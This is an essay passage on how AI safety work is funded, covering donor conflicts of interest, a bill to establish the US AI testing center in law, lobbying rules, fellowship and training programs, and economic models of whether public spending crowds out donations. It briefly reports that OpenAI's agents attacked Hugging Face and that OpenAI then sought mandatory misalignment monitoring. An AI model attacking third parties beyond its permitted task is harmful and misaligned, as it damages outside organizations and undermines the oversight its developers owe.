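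Coefficient Giving's default policy of giving away its stakes in AI companies is the closest a funder has come to a reply. It covers the foundation's own holdings but not shares its donors keep. METR has gone further by refusing gifts from employees of the leading AI companies, and it has support from older foundations, such as Pew and Packard, whose fortunes don't come from AI. METR is better protected than an organization with one large donor, though it can't know what every supporter owns.

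### Who would pay for embedded evaluators and auditors

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, used *We Must Pace the Frontier* to call for outside evaluators to work inside AI companies. He committed Anthropic to doing this, and Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would too. Later that month, both companies signed the voluntary White House accord on outside auditors. As reported, neither the pledges nor the accord settled who would pay the evaluators or auditors.

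The Hugging Face investigation used about $67,000 worth of OpenAI's models a day, which gives a rough idea of what an embedded team might cost. At that rate, a team working 250 days a year at one company would use nearly $17 million worth, more than the American center's annual appropriation. Routine work would need less computing than an emergency, but the company would probably still have to supply it free. METR's policy lets it accept free computing, but it would need donors or governments to pay the salaries.

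Donors could afford to place small teams at several companies, but they would be paying for a safety service that very rich companies could buy themselves, leaving less money for research that no company wants to fund. If the companies paid instead, each could look for a lenient auditor. A government could avoid both problems by charging all large developers a fee and choosing the evaluators itself, but a voluntary accord gives it no power to collect the fee.

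OpenAI paid METR no fee, but it chose the investigators, agreed on the questions with them and set the dates. An embedded evaluator paid by a donor would face the same limits unless the evaluator's contract allowed investigations to extend to the company's training methods and safeguards.

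## Who pays for policy advocacy and training

METR and Redwood had no legal right to investigate OpenAI, and no law defines the duties of the US center. Only Congress can change either at the national level. Donors pay for much of the work of persuading Congress and training the people who advise it, as in the common description of AI safety funding. But AI companies also pay for advocacy, and they are freer to lobby than most donors are.

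### The bill to put the center into law

Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced H.R. 9363, the AI Security and Innovation Act, on June 18, 2026, according to FastDemocracy's *HR 9363* (2026). The bill would amend a 2020 law on national AI policy to establish the center in statute, so an administration could no longer abolish it without Congress.

Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that the bill would authorize $20 million a year for fiscal years 2027 through 2032. That is twice the center's current appropriation but less than the $27 million the administration requested for 2027.

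On June 4, Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a discussion draft of a broader bill, the Great American AI Act. It would have authorized $100 million a year for three years, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan 'Great American AI Act' draft proposes new federal AI governance framework*. When Obernolte introduced H.R. 9363 two weeks later, the annual figure was four-fifths lower.

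The House science committee took up the bill on June 25. Obernolte called $20 million "insufficient" and offered an amendment to restore the $100 million, then withdrew it. He said nobody could yet know exactly how much the center needed, but that this would be clearer when the bill was ready for the House floor. He also withdrew an amendment to lift a cap on how many technical experts the center could hire.

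The committee's leaders also seemed to want more money. Brian Babin, the Republican chairman, said in *Opening Statement of Chairman Brian Babin at Full Committee Markup* that funding should "perhaps be higher than the proposed amendments", but he didn't want the authorization to endanger the bill. Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat, said she would have supported the $100 million, according to FedScoop. They may have thought a larger sum would lose the bill votes elsewhere in Congress.

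The House Science Committee approved the bill by 29 votes to none. Its record of the meeting lists several successful amendments that would give the center more work without changing the $20 million. Members added standards for AI agents, research on how to explain and interpret models, and a duty to follow trends in AI systems that do AI research on their own.

The House had not voted on the bill by mid-September. Saxena (2026) reports in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that Obernolte hoped to combine it with related bills for a floor vote in December. The bill will lapse if it hasn't become law when the current Congress ends in early January 2027.

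Democrats won majorities in both chambers in November. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that Trahan was rewriting the FRONTIER Act, which contains the draft's safety rules for large developers, and might proceed without Obernolte. A split between the two sponsors could make a combined bill harder to pass. The part about the center has enough support in both parties that someone could easily reintroduce it next year. The new sponsor would have to decide what to call the center, since H.R. 9363 names it the Center for AI Security and Innovation and the administration has since chosen another name.

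### Who pressed for the center

Outside groups had been asking Congress to fund the center's work for two years before the bill. In April 2024, more than 80 organizations, companies and universities signed a letter urging Congress to fund NIST's AI budget request in full. The Federation of American Scientists (2024) says it led the effort with Americans for Responsible Innovation, the Center for AI Safety, Public Knowledge and BSA, a trade association of software companies.

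A second coalition wrote to the House in May 2025. Public Knowledge's *FY26 NIST Funding Coalition Letter House* (2025) lists among its signatories Anthropic, civil liberties advocates at the Center for Democracy & Technology, and AI safety groups such as FAR.AI, Encode AI, the Center for AI Policy and the Future of Life Institute. A further appeal to House appropriators, Americans for Responsible Innovation's *House Letter FY27 NIST CAISI Funding* (2026), points out that the center received $10 million of the $1.85 billion Congress gave NIST, or about half of one percent.

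These letters concerned annual appropriations, which Congress can raise without passing a separate statute authorizing the center. Think tanks were among those who argued for such a statute. Brookings' *A technical AI government agency plays a vital role* (2025) argues that Congress should authorize the institute permanently and staff it with well-paid, nonpartisan experts. Its model is NIST's testing of facial recognition software. Developers have submitted their software voluntarily since 2017, and the testing helps buyers compare products.

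No single funder supports all the groups behind the letters, and their funders have different interests. Coefficient Giving, an effective altruist funder, has supported the Center for AI Safety and is one of FAR.AI's main donors. The Future of Life Institute got most of its money from a 2021 gift of cryptocurrency from Vitalik Buterin, a cofounder of Ethereum. BSA is funded by its member companies' dues. Brad Carson, the former congressman who heads Americans for Responsible Innovation, also helps lead Public First Action, a political group to which Anthropic gave $20 million in February 2026.

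### What OpenAI asked for

OpenAI also wanted a bigger testing center, but not one that could stop it from releasing a model. Reuters' *OpenAI's Altman to urge US lawmakers not to require AI model approvals* (2026) reports that Sam Altman went to Washington in June to ask for more money for AI testing at the Commerce Department. OpenAI wanted the department to hire more scientists with expertise in cybersecurity, biological weapons and national security. The Next Web's *Sam Altman tells Congress to fund AI testing* points out that Altman was asking for resources while also asking lawmakers to avoid a particular kind of regulation.

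OpenAI published a policy blueprint the same month. It would require the center's evaluation before a release, but the center couldn't block the release, and a developer could go ahead if the center missed its deadline. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) objects that such a requirement is only as strong as the center's capacity to keep up with every new model. If Congress adopted the blueprint but kept the center's funding at $10 million, companies might often be able to wait out the deadline.

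The blueprint also relies on a private assessment industry that hardly exists yet. The Institute for Security and Technology suggests that government staff might do the job faster and more independently, since there are only about five leading developers to assess. This is a good argument for funding the center properly before creating a market in which companies could choose their assessors.

OpenAI went further in September, after its agents had attacked Hugging Face. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns*, it asked for compulsory incident reports, compulsory monitoring of models for misalignment, and alignment evaluations that models must pass before deployment. The last requirement sounds closer to the approvals Altman had opposed in June, although much depends on who would decide whether a model passes. In a statement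 that month, OpenAI also promised to build voluntary standards with other developers "with or without government support".

### How much the advocates achieved

Congress gave the center $10 million in each of three consecutive years, and advocates sent their first two coalition letters during that period. The letters may have helped prevent a cut, but they didn't produce an increase.

The statute has gone further, but Obernolte had his own reasons for wanting one. He and other members had already tried to establish the institute by law in 2024. MeriTalk's *Obernolte Plans to Introduce Bill to Permanently Establish CAISI* reports that his plan built on recommendations from a bipartisan task force he had helped lead. He thought it "unhealthy" for each new administration to start a new agency, and he wanted the center to develop evaluation tools that regulators of particular industries could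 use. Advocates could have influenced the task force, but the public record doesn't show whether its members would have reached a different conclusion without them.

Events probably mattered more than letters. In January 2026 Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, supported a statute but wanted the center to concentrate on standards, which he considered NIST's strength. Anthropic then announced Mythos, and OpenAI admitted its role in the Hugging Face attack. The day after that admission, in July, Kratsios told Congress that the center needed more resources to test models. At the hearing, Obernolte cited the attack as proof that the center's work was urgent and repeated that the center would eventually need close to $100 million a year.

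Federal disclosure reports can show how much an organization spends on lobbying and which bills it lobbies on, but not what its lobbyists told a member of Congress or whether they changed the member's mind. Crediting donors is even harder when companies ask for the same thing. At the conference Saxena covered, Sam Liccardo, a California Democrat, said that large developers and safety advocates both support disclosure and outside audits. A vote for either policy wouldn't show whose money had influenced it. Their influence would be easier to compare on a question that divides them, such as whether a government should be able to block a release.

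### Why public money can't pay for lobbying

American nonprofits can't use federal grant money to lobby on legislation. They can still lobby with other money if they keep the accounts separate, and they can give a legislature technical information it has asked for. Social welfare organizations, known in US tax law as 501(c)(4)s, face a stricter rule and can't receive federal grants if they lobby at all.

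British rules have a similar effect. The government's standard grant terms forbid recipients to spend the money on paid lobbying of Parliament or ministers, or on petitioning for more funding. Recipients can still give evidence to parliamentary committees, and they can recommend policies if that is the purpose of the grant. The government adopted these terms in late 2016, after charities and academics objected to a broader ban. A think tank could therefore use a government grant to study who should pay for harm caused by AI, but not to campaign for a liability bill.

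Private money comes with restrictions too. American tax law treats three kinds of nonprofit differently:

| Organization | Lobbying on legislation | Can US donors deduct their gifts? |
|---|---|---|
| Public charity, such as a typical think tank | Limited | Yes |
| Private foundation, usually financed by one family or company | A prohibitive tax on nearly all of it | Yes |
| Social welfare organization | No limit | Generally no |

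Most public charities can choose to have their lobbying limit set by a formula. They may spend 20 percent of their first $500,000 in expenses on lobbying, 15 percent of the next $500,000, 10 percent of the $500,000 after that and 5 percent of the rest, up to a total of $1 million. A charity with $2 million in expenses could spend $250,000 on lobbying. Research that sets out the arguments fairly doesn't count as lobbying, even if it reaches a conclusion about a bill.

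A private foundation can't earmark a grant for lobbying, but it can give general support to a public charity, which can decide to spend some of its budget on lobbying. The charity has to make that decision on its own, which is one reason foundations often prefer to describe their grants as support for research and education.

Coefficient Giving's *Request for Proposals* for AI governance, which closed in January 2026, offered money for research on policy and law, international coordination, training programs and organizations' general operating costs. Grants typically ranged from $200,000 to $2 million a year for one or two years. Applicants could complete the first form in under an hour and usually heard back within three weeks.

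Coefficient Giving later paused the call, partly to give its staff more time to seek out projects themselves. This may well lead to better grants, but it also gives the staff more say over which policy ideas get developed, because researchers they don't know have one less way to reach them. Perhaps 30 to 60 people worldwide investigate and recommend AI safety grants as their main job, so a few shared opinions among them could shape much of the donor-funded policy debate.

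AI companies face far fewer limits and can lobby as much as they like, though they can't deduct the cost from their taxes. Most of the money that can go directly into campaigns for AI laws therefore comes from companies and from individuals willing to give up a tax deduction. If donors stopped funding advocates, OpenAI and Anthropic would still lobby in Washington for a center that suits them.

### Governments and their critics

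A government body also has little reason to fund its own critics. The US center can't pay a nonprofit to lobby for a larger budget, and the officials who oversee it would be unlikely to fund criticism of how they run it. When the administration stopped the center from publishing its assessments, members of Congress asked why. A think tank that relied on Commerce Department grants might have hesitated to ask the same question.

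Governments pay for some criticism of their policies through bodies that ministers don't directly control. Research councils fund academics who criticize government policy, and legislatures employ auditors. The draft Great American AI Act would have required one such auditor, the Government Accountability Office, to evaluate how federal agencies adopt AI. These auditors can embarrass a department, but they mostly examine how it carries out existing policy and don't campaign to change that policy.

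Private donors, like governments, can discourage criticism of themselves. An advocacy group that depends on Coefficient Giving has good reason not to criticize it, and other groups may hold back because they hope to apply for its grants. Having several funders with different opinions would protect critics better than replacing government funding with money from one foundation.

### Fellows in government offices

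The Horizon Institute for Public Service, an American nonprofit founded in 2022, pays people with technical expertise to work in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. Its main early funder was Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving. Fellows work on AI, biotechnology and other new technologies, usually for a year or two, and the host office doesn't have to pay their salaries.

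In October 2023, Politico reported that Open Philanthropy was funding more than a dozen AI fellows through Horizon, some of them in congressional offices that were drafting AI policy. Critics argued that people linked to effective altruism were directing Congress toward speculative catastrophes and away from present harms, such as biased software. They also feared that remedies popular in the movement, such as licenses for advanced models, would protect the largest AI companies from competition. Open Philanthropy had ties to some of these companies, including an earlier grant to OpenAI.

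Horizon's defenders reply that Congress badly needs technical help, that Horizon rather than its funders selects the fellows, and that congressional offices decide whom to host and what work to give them. Fellows answer to the member of Congress they work for, who can ignore their advice. Many fellows work on subjects unrelated to human extinction.

The reply is a convincing rebuttal of the idea that a donor was dictating legislation, and nobody has published evidence that a fellow changed a bill on a funder's behalf. But donors can have influence without giving orders, because a program financed by people who worry about AI catastrophes will tend to attract applicants who share that worry, and a busy office may rely heavily on the only person there who understands the technology. Congress closed its Office of Technology Assessment in 1995, so members have fewer neutral experts to consult.

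Removing the movement's money wouldn't necessarily have made the advice more neutral. In December 2023, Politico reported that Microsoft, OpenAI, Google, IBM and Nvidia were helping to pay for AI fellows in the Senate. These companies had a more direct financial interest in the bills than Dustin Moskovitz did. Their money went through the American Association for the Advancement of Science, which, like Horizon, acted as an intermediary between funders and fellows.

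Congress could settle much of the argument by paying for the experts itself. Thirty experts at $150,000 a year each would cost $4.5 million, less than half of the center's budget. Demand for them is likely to grow. Lau and colleagues report that House members from both parties launched an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus of more than two dozen members in November 2026 to help write AI bills and assess the causes of AI incidents. The caucus plans to draw on its members' contacts in industry, government and the intelligence community. Industry contacts may know the most about an incident but may also work for the company that caused it.

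### Training researchers

MATS, short for ML Alignment & Theory Scholars, trains researchers rather than policy staff. Its scholars spend about three months on a project with an experienced mentor, mostly in Berkeley or London, and some then get an extension. The program began as a side project of students connected to the Stanford Existential Risks Initiative. In 2019, Open Philanthropy made its first grant to what became MATS, for $250,000. The first cohort had five scholars, and MATS had no permanent full-time staff at the time.

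MATS now runs several cohorts a year of around 100 scholars each. Coefficient Giving remains its largest supporter, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund and individual donors have also contributed. Recent scholars have each received a stipend of about $15,000 and about $12,000 of computing. That comes to about $2.7 million for a cohort of 100, before MATS pays for housing, offices and staff. Stipends and computing for a dozen cohorts would cost about $32 million, close to what Redwood probably receives from Coefficient Giving in a year.

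MATS reports that more than 80 percent of its alumni work full-time on AI safety and security. Coefficient Giving's chief executive, Alexander Berger, says MATS alumni make up a meaningful part of the safety staff at some of the largest AI companies and government institutes. Others have started organizations, including Jesse Hoogland, who cofounded Timaeus after MATS and later moved to Resolution. Former scholars also helped found the Center for AI Policy, which signed the 2025 letter on NIST's budget.

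It is hard to know how much of this is due to the program. MATS accepts only 4 to 7 percent of applicants, which implies roughly 1,400 to 2,500 applications for a cohort of 100, and the people it accepts might have found safety jobs anyway. MATS could learn more by comparing its scholars' careers with those of applicants who narrowly missed a place. Even if only a quarter of the scholars owed their safety careers to the program, a few million dollars would be a reasonable price for 20 or so additional researchers.

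The government institutes benefit from donor-funded training without paying for it. A former scholar who joins the UK institute arrives with research experience that a donor funded, though the institute then has to outbid AI companies to keep them. Companies benefit too, and one of them, Anthropic, has started to pay for its own training. The Anthropic Fellows Program funds people from outside the company to do safety research with its staff as mentors. It is partly a hiring program, because Anthropic can assess possible recruits over a long period.

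### Training that governments pay for

Governments pay for a lot of training, but little of it is specifically about AI safety. Britain comes closest through UK Research and Innovation, a public funder that supports centers for doctoral training, including one on safe and trusted AI run by King's College London and Imperial College London. That center emphasizes systems whose reasoning people can check against explicit rules, whereas MATS scholars mostly study large neural networks. A doctorate also takes about four years, and a student who started in 2022 would have chosen a topic before ChatGPT came out.

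The US government also pays for placements. AAAS sends many scientists to federal agencies, which usually cover the cost. Scientific societies or other outside sponsors generally fund the fellows it sends to Congress.

Some members of Congress want to expand public training. The House science committee voted 35 to 0 for the Workforce for AI Trust Act on the same day it approved H.R. 9363. The act would have the National Science Foundation support fellowships, short courses and workshops for people who build, evaluate or govern AI systems. The committee added support for independent testing to the bill. A separate bill would expand scholarships and fellowships in AI, and another would make permanent a pilot program, begun in 2024, that gives researchers and students computing power.

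In November, House Republicans proposed the BRIDGE AI Act, which would create something closer to a public version of Horizon. The federal cybersecurity agency CISA would run a pilot program to bring in AI specialists from national laboratories, federally funded research centers, universities and private companies, according to ExecutiveGov's *House Republicans Introduce Bills to Address AI Cyberthreats*. The list doesn't include nonprofits such as METR and Redwood, whose staff recently investigated a major AI attack. Specialists on loan from a company could bring equally useful knowledge, but CISA would need to keep them away from decisions that affect their employer.

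Governments also pay for conferences. In November 2024 the United States hosted the first meeting of an international network of AI safety institutes in San Francisco. Brookings notes that the American institute had also assembled a consortium of more than 280 companies, universities and other organizations to work on guidelines. Such conferences mostly connect people who already work in the field. Students deciding whether to enter the field are more likely to attend a donor-funded course or workshop.

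## Whether public money displaces donations

Governments and donors both pay for testing, alignment research and training, so each could respond to the other's spending by cutting its own. Public spending on a cause crowds out donations when it leads donors to give less to that cause, and crowds them in when it leads donors to give more. Most research on these effects covers fields such as social services, but the basic model applies to any donor.

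### How a donor might respond

Suppose a donor with wealth W gives g to AI safety, on which the government spends t. The donor keeps W − g for everything else. A number a, between 0 and 1, measures how much the donor cares about AI safety compared with everything else. The donor chooses the gift that makes this sum as large as possible:

(1 − a) · ln(W − g) + a · ln(g + t)

The logarithms make each additional dollar matter less than the previous one. The second term adds g and t, which assumes that the donor cares about the total spent on AI safety and not about who spends it.

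At the best gift, the last dollar kept is worth as much to the donor as the last dollar given. The last dollar kept is worth (1 − a)/(W − g), and the last dollar given is worth a/(g + t). Setting the two equal and solving for g gives:

g = aW − (1 − a)t

If W is 1,000 and a is 0.4, the donor gives 400 when the government spends nothing. When the government spends 100, the donor gives 340 and total spending rises from 400 to 440, so the 100 of public money adds only 40. If public spending reached about 667, the donor would stop giving.

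Public spending of 100 has the same effect as giving the donor 100, because it pays for something the donor would have bought anyway. This donor wants 40 percent of all available money to go to AI safety, so 40 of the 100 stays there and the donor takes back the other 60. A less committed donor would take back more, such as 90 if a were 0.1.

The example assumes that other people pay the taxes. If the government raised the whole 100 from this donor, the donor would have 900 left and would give 300. Total spending would stay at 400, which is complete crowding out. A rich donor pays only a tiny part of a testing institute's budget through taxes, so the original example is closer to AI safety.

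### Donors who value their own gift

Many people also get something out of giving itself. Andreoni (1990), in *Impure Altruism and Donations to Public Goods*, calls this a "warm glow" and lists social pressure, guilt and sympathy among the other possible motives. Ottoni-Wilhelm, Vesterlund and Xie (2017), in *Why Do People Give?*, use a version of the model that adds a term for the donor's own gift, with a weight b:

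(1 − a − b) · ln(W − g) + a · ln(g + t) + b · ln(g)

If a is 0.3 and b is 0.1, this donor also gives 400 when the government spends nothing. When the government spends 100, the gift falls to about 358, a drop of 42 instead of 60. A donor who cared only about the warm glow would keep giving 400.

Crowding out also weakens as public spending grows. If the government spends 1,000, the same donor gives 200. Another 100 of public money then reduces the gift by only about 5, because the cause already has plenty of money and the donor gives mostly for the satisfaction of giving.

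Ottoni-Wilhelm and colleagues tested this prediction with the American Red Cross. They paired each participant with a child whose home had been damaged by fire. A foundation had already put a fixed sum toward books for the child, and only the participant could add to it. Crowding out was nearly complete when the foundation's sum was small and less complete when it was large. If donors to AI safety behave similarly, public money was most likely to displace donations around 2023, when the field was small.

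The experiment also suggests that donors' motives can't be inferred from a single fall in donations. A drop of 80 cents for each public dollar could come from donors who care mainly about results or from donors who care only about their own gift, and the two groups would respond differently to the next increase in public spending.

If governments funded the same things as effective altruist funders, these funders should be among the first to move their money elsewhere. According to *Do Government Grants to Charities Crowd Private Donations Out or In?* (Andreoni, 2019), public money crowds out donations completely only if donors judge a gift solely by its consequences. Effective altruism encourages donors to think in roughly that way.

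### When public and private money work together

Governments and donors often buy different things, so adding g and t can be misleading. Suppose that every dollar of government testing needs a dollar of donor-funded research on new tests, and that extra money on either side is useless. A donor with wealth of 1,000 and a = 0.4 would then match government spending up to 400, giving 100 when the government spends 100 and 200 when it spends 200.

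Most real cases are less extreme. For example, the UK institute's free testing software makes a grant to a nonprofit evaluator more attractive, but it also lets a donor get the same work done for less money. In some versions of the model, these two effects cancel exactly and the donor gives the same amount. Public money can therefore complement donations without increasing them.

### What happened to American and Canadian charities

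American evidence suggests that crowding out can be large and easy to miss. *Is crowding out due entirely to fundraising?* (Andreoni and Payne, 2011) studied the tax returns of 8,062 charities from 1985 to 2002. Most of the charities provided social services, housing or food. In a simple comparison, each extra dollar of government grants was associated with about 2.5 cents more in donations.

That comparison is misleading because the same events attract both kinds of money. After a hurricane, governments and donors both give more to a relief charity, even if some donors would have given more without the government's help. Andreoni and Payne therefore looked for changes in grants that were unrelated to need. They used the seniority of each state's members of Congress, which affects how much federal money local charities receive but shouldn't directly affect how much donors want to give. They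 estimated that each extra dollar of grants reduced donations by about 76 cents.

The estimate is imprecise, with a margin of error that runs from about 18 cents to more than a dollar, and seniority is a fairly weak predictor of grants. Still, the two methods give estimates with opposite signs, which is a good reason to distrust simple comparisons.

Donations seem to have fallen because charities asked for less money, and donors had little to do with it. Each dollar of government grants led charities to cut fundraising by about 14 cents, and each dollar of fundraising had been bringing in more than five dollars. Together, these figures account for the whole drop in donations. Managers may have cut fundraising because they dislike it and had already met their goals for the year.

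The explanation that charities fundraise less after receiving government grants fits AI safety poorly. Large foundations have staff who look for organizations to support, so they don't need fundraising appeals to prompt them to give. Also, most public spending on AI safety goes to the government's own staff and contractors, which gives nonprofits no new income and so no reason to fundraise less. A group that won a large government grant might put less effort into its next foundation application, but most government grants to these groups have been small so far.

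Canadian data are more relevant to AI safety because they separate giving by individuals from giving by institutions. In *Crowding Out Charitable Contributions in Canada*, Andreoni and Payne found that government grants barely changed what charities received from individuals. Total donations still fell, partly because other charities gave less. Andreoni's later summary puts the fall at close to 100 percent of the grants. This is a bad sign for AI safety, where a few foundations supply most of the private money.

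### What happened to British charities

Andreoni, Payne and Smith (2014), in *Do grants to charities crowd out other income?*, reached a more hopeful conclusion. They examined 5,071 applications to a British program, funded by the National Lottery, that gave charities grants for large projects. Assessors scored every application, but committees made the final decisions. Among charities with similar scores, winning was partly luck, because a committee might have wanted to spread money across regions or received many strong applications that month.

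The researchers compared how winners' and losers' incomes changed after the grant decision. Winners' total income rose by a little over 20 percent relative to losers'. Among charities with annual incomes between £10,000 and £100,000, each pound of grant money raised total income by about a pound over five years, so the grants did not measurably displace other income.

Charities with incomes between £100,000 and £1 million gained about £1.64 for every pound they were granted. Among close calls, the gain was £1.11 or £1.50, depending on how the researchers defined a close call, and neither figure was statistically distinguishable from £1. Andreoni later described the results as pointing to crowding in, but the original article calls them only suggestive.

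The study couldn't detect an effect on charities with incomes above £1 million, partly because a typical award of about £140,000 was small next to their budgets. It is therefore weak evidence about organizations as large as Redwood or METR. It is more relevant to grants from Britain's Alignment Project, which, like the lottery program, often funds new projects by people with few other sources of money.

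Andreoni and colleagues also suggest why foundations might respond less favorably than individuals to a government grant. The grant can reassure a small donor that a charity is good, but a foundation's staff have probably already formed their own opinion.

### Which estimate fits a few large donors

Estimates of whether public money displaces donations depend heavily on the research method. *Government support and charitable donations* (De Wit and Bekkers, 2017), a meta-analysis, found that in experiments an extra dollar of government support reduced donations by an average of 64 cents. In other data, donations rose by an average of 6 cents. About two-thirds of all the estimates showed donations falling. IZA World of Labor's *Does government spending crowd out voluntary labor and donations?* concludes that there is little evidence of crowding out.

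An experimenter usually tells participants exactly how much others have given, whereas most people who give to a food bank don't know what it gets from the government. A large AI safety funder is more like a participant in an experiment, since its staff can look up the UK institute's budget and often know the people who work there. But participants in experiments can usually fund exactly the same thing as the other contributor, which donors to AI safety can rarely do. The average of 64 cents is therefore probably too high for AI safety as a whole, though it may be about right for a benchmark that either government or philanthropy could fund.

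De Wit and Bekkers also found that studies of governments' direct spending were more likely to detect crowding out than studies of grants to organizations. That is relevant because the budgets of the British and American institutes are mostly direct spending.

These averages are a weak basis for predicting AI safety donations. When thousands of people give, their individual quirks mostly cancel out, but in AI safety, a change of strategy by a few leaders of the largest foundation could outweigh any general tendency. Even for ordinary charity, De Wit, Bekkers and Wiepking reviewed four theories of how government funding affects donations in *Crowding-out or crowding-in* and found that none adequately explains the mixed results.

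### Did donations fall?

Donations to AI safety have grown quickly since governments began paying for it. The LessWrong analysis found the closest thing to a fall in Coefficient Giving's technical grants for work other than evaluation, which declined in 2023 and 2024 as the first institutes were starting up.

Coefficient Giving has a more mundane explanation for being behind on technical research at that time. It says it was slow to act on its view that AI progress had made such research more valuable, and in 2025 it described itself as catching up. This explanation is more believable because it is embarrassing for a funder to admit.

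Rising totals still don't rule out displacement. In the model, suppose the donor's wealth doubles from 1,000 to 2,000 and a rises from 0.4 to 0.5, while public spending rises from 0 to 100. The gift rises from 400 to 950, but it would have been 1,000 without public spending, so public spending displaced 50.

Something similar has happened in AI safety, where advances in AI make some donors richer and both donors and governments more worried. Stan reports that Coefficient Giving's Alexander Berger compares the new giving he projects from AI wealth to the annual spending of four or five Gates Foundations. Incidents such as the Hugging Face attack affect the data much as a hurricane does in the American study, because they can persuade both governments and philanthropists to spend more.

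The British institute and the American center together have budgets of about $100 million a year, which puts a rough limit on how much private funding they could displace. If every public dollar had displaced a dollar from Coefficient Giving, the foundation's 2025 commitments would have fallen from about $450 million to the actual $351 million, a serious loss. In 2026, the same $100 million would be less than a tenth of the foundation's expected total of over $1 billion, so even complete displacement would make only a modest difference.

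A better estimate would require a change in public spending that was unrelated to donors' wealth or worries. Britain's extra £120 million in October 2026 doesn't qualify, because it followed a year of alarming incidents. The American administration's decision to stop its center from publishing assessments is a more promising case, since the reasons were probably political. If donors see government assessments as a substitute for ones they fund themselves, they should have funded more after June 2026. Coefficient Giving greatly increased its support for Epoch AI that year, but it was also increasing its support for many other organizations.

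### Did donors move to other work?

Donors can respond to public spending by changing causes without giving less overall. *Government Expenditures and Philanthropic Donations* (de Wit, 2017) found signs of this in data from 19 countries. Where governments spent more on health and social protection, donors gave more to the environment, international aid and the arts. De Wit considers the evidence inconclusive because the sample is small.

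If AI safety donors behaved the same way, they would have left testing to governments and moved toward alignment research, advocacy and training. Coefficient Giving's large grant to Resolution for alignment research fits this pattern. But its support for Epoch AI doesn't, and neither does the large share of its 2024 technical grants that went to evaluations and benchmarks, since the UK institute was already testing models by then.

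Donors were also interested in alignment research and training before the first government institutes existed, so their interest can't have begun as a response to public spending. The UK government later began to fund alignment too, just as donors were preparing to spend much more on it. Both seem to have responded mainly to new research ideas and growing concern about AI.

If some donors did move away from testing, the public money would still have been useful. Suppose an institute pays for $10 million of testing that a donor had planned to fund, and the donor gives the money to alignment research instead. Donations for testing have fallen, but the field as a whole has gained $10 million. Crowding out is a loss to AI safety only if the donor gives the money to other causes or keeps it.

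### What donors give as their reasons

Coefficient Giving says it aims to make progress on the most "important and neglected" problems, so it should care a good deal about what governments already fund. Yet it hardly mentions public budgets when it publicly explains why it is giving more. In 2026, it cited the possibility that transformative AI will arrive within a few years and the need to prepare organizations for a wave of new donors.

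A year earlier, Coefficient Giving had argued that AI safety was underfunded by comparing it with climate change. It estimated that philanthropists gave $9 billion to $15 billion to reduce climate risks in 2023, about 20 times what they gave to AI safety in 2024. The comparison leaves out government spending in both fields. A donor who treated public and private money as interchangeable would want the combined totals.

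This silence is only weak evidence that public spending doesn't affect the foundation's decisions. The foundation wrote both explanations partly to attract donors and founders, and mentioning large public budgets would have made them less persuasive. Its staff may also discuss government spending when they assess particular grants, most of which the public hears little about.

When the foundation does mention government institutes, it usually presents them as users of the work it funds, such as benchmarks and the kind of research that Redwood pioneered. In these examples, public spending makes a grant more valuable by supporting institutes that can use its results.

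Coefficient Giving also argues that money is less interchangeable in policy work than in many other causes. A conservative group benefits from recognizably conservative donors, and a group working on European policy benefits from European ones. Good Ventures, its main funding partner, also declines some promising grants. Coefficient Giving says that, partly for these reasons, it can usually offer outside donors opportunities two to five times as cost-effective as Good Ventures' next grant. In the basic model that ratio would be one, because a dollar buys the same thing whoever gives it. The figure comes from an appeal for donors, so it may be too high.

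Nonprofits' own rules can cause outside funding to attract donations instead of displacing them. Many of Coefficient Giving's top grantees want less than half of their money to come from any one source. If such a group keeps Good Ventures' share just below half, each dollar from another source lets it accept almost another dollar from Good Ventures. A government grant could have the same effect, though an advocacy group might not want one.

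### How donors affect public spending

Donors can also crowd out governments. A finance ministry might see that nonprofits such as METR have plenty of money and decide that a public institute needs less. The model also applies in this direction if officials care only about total spending. But officials don't seem to have given this reason publicly. When members of Congress settled on $20 million a year for the American center in H.R. 9363, they talked about uncertainty over its needs and the risk to the bill.

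Private money did pay for one of the center's early staff. Rob Reich, a political philosopher at Stanford University, joined in April 2024, when it was still called the US AI Safety Institute. In *The Role of AISIs in AI Governance*, Reich (2025) recalls that he was roughly its fifth employee and that Stanford paid him, at no cost to the government. American law allows outside organizations, often universities or foundations, to pay for people who work as full-time federal employees, which Reich called "bizarre".

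Congress had not authorized the institute, so it started with what Reich described as "couch change" from the Commerce Department's budget. It had about 20 to 25 people that summer, so even one employee it didn't have to pay was a noticeable part of the staff. Such arrangements help an agency get started, but they may also make its budget look more adequate than it is.

Donors are more likely to displace public work by competing for staff. Coefficient Giving encourages its grantees to consider paying higher salaries "to compete for top talent". Suppose only 200 people can do a certain kind of testing, and nonprofits and governments employ all of them. Donors could spend $20 million to raise each person's salary by $100,000 without increasing the amount of testing. An institute with a fixed budget would have to match the offers or lose people.

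Higher pay may partly explain why the UK institute's alignment researchers left for Resolution, although their leader gave family reasons for his own move. Donors cause only some of this competition for staff, since AI companies pay even more. Donor-funded training should eventually ease it, but Coefficient Giving can approve a higher salary much faster than anyone can train a good researcher.

Donors may also have helped create the public institutes. Reich remembers AI safety around 2015 as mainly a concern of effective altruists, who had funding from Open Philanthropy and talked about existential risk. People in the field later began to talk about catastrophic risk instead, and demonstrated to national security officials how AI might help someone make a biological weapon. Reich thinks this got the officials' attention as talk of human extinction had not.

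He admits he can't name anyone who planned this strategy, so his account is an informed impression rather than documented history. If he is right, a fairly small amount of early philanthropy led governments to spend money they would otherwise have spent later or not at all. That could easily outweigh whatever spending donors have since displaced.

### Reich's argument for foundations

In *Just Giving* (2018), Reich also discusses why a democracy should tolerate large foundations. He treats them as a problem because they let rich people turn private wealth into public influence, usually with a tax break, and neither voters nor customers can remove the people who run them.

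But Reich argues that the same lack of accountability can be useful, and that foundations justify their role by taking long-term risks that governments avoid. Politicians need results before the next election, and companies need them before investors lose patience, but a foundation can pay for an experiment that may take decades or fail completely. If the experiment succeeds, the public can decide through its government whether to adopt the idea and fund it on a larger scale.

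The early history of AI safety fits this argument well. Open Philanthropy funded MATS when it was very small, and some of its alumni later went to work for government institutes. A public institute also took up a line of Redwood's research that donors had paid to develop.

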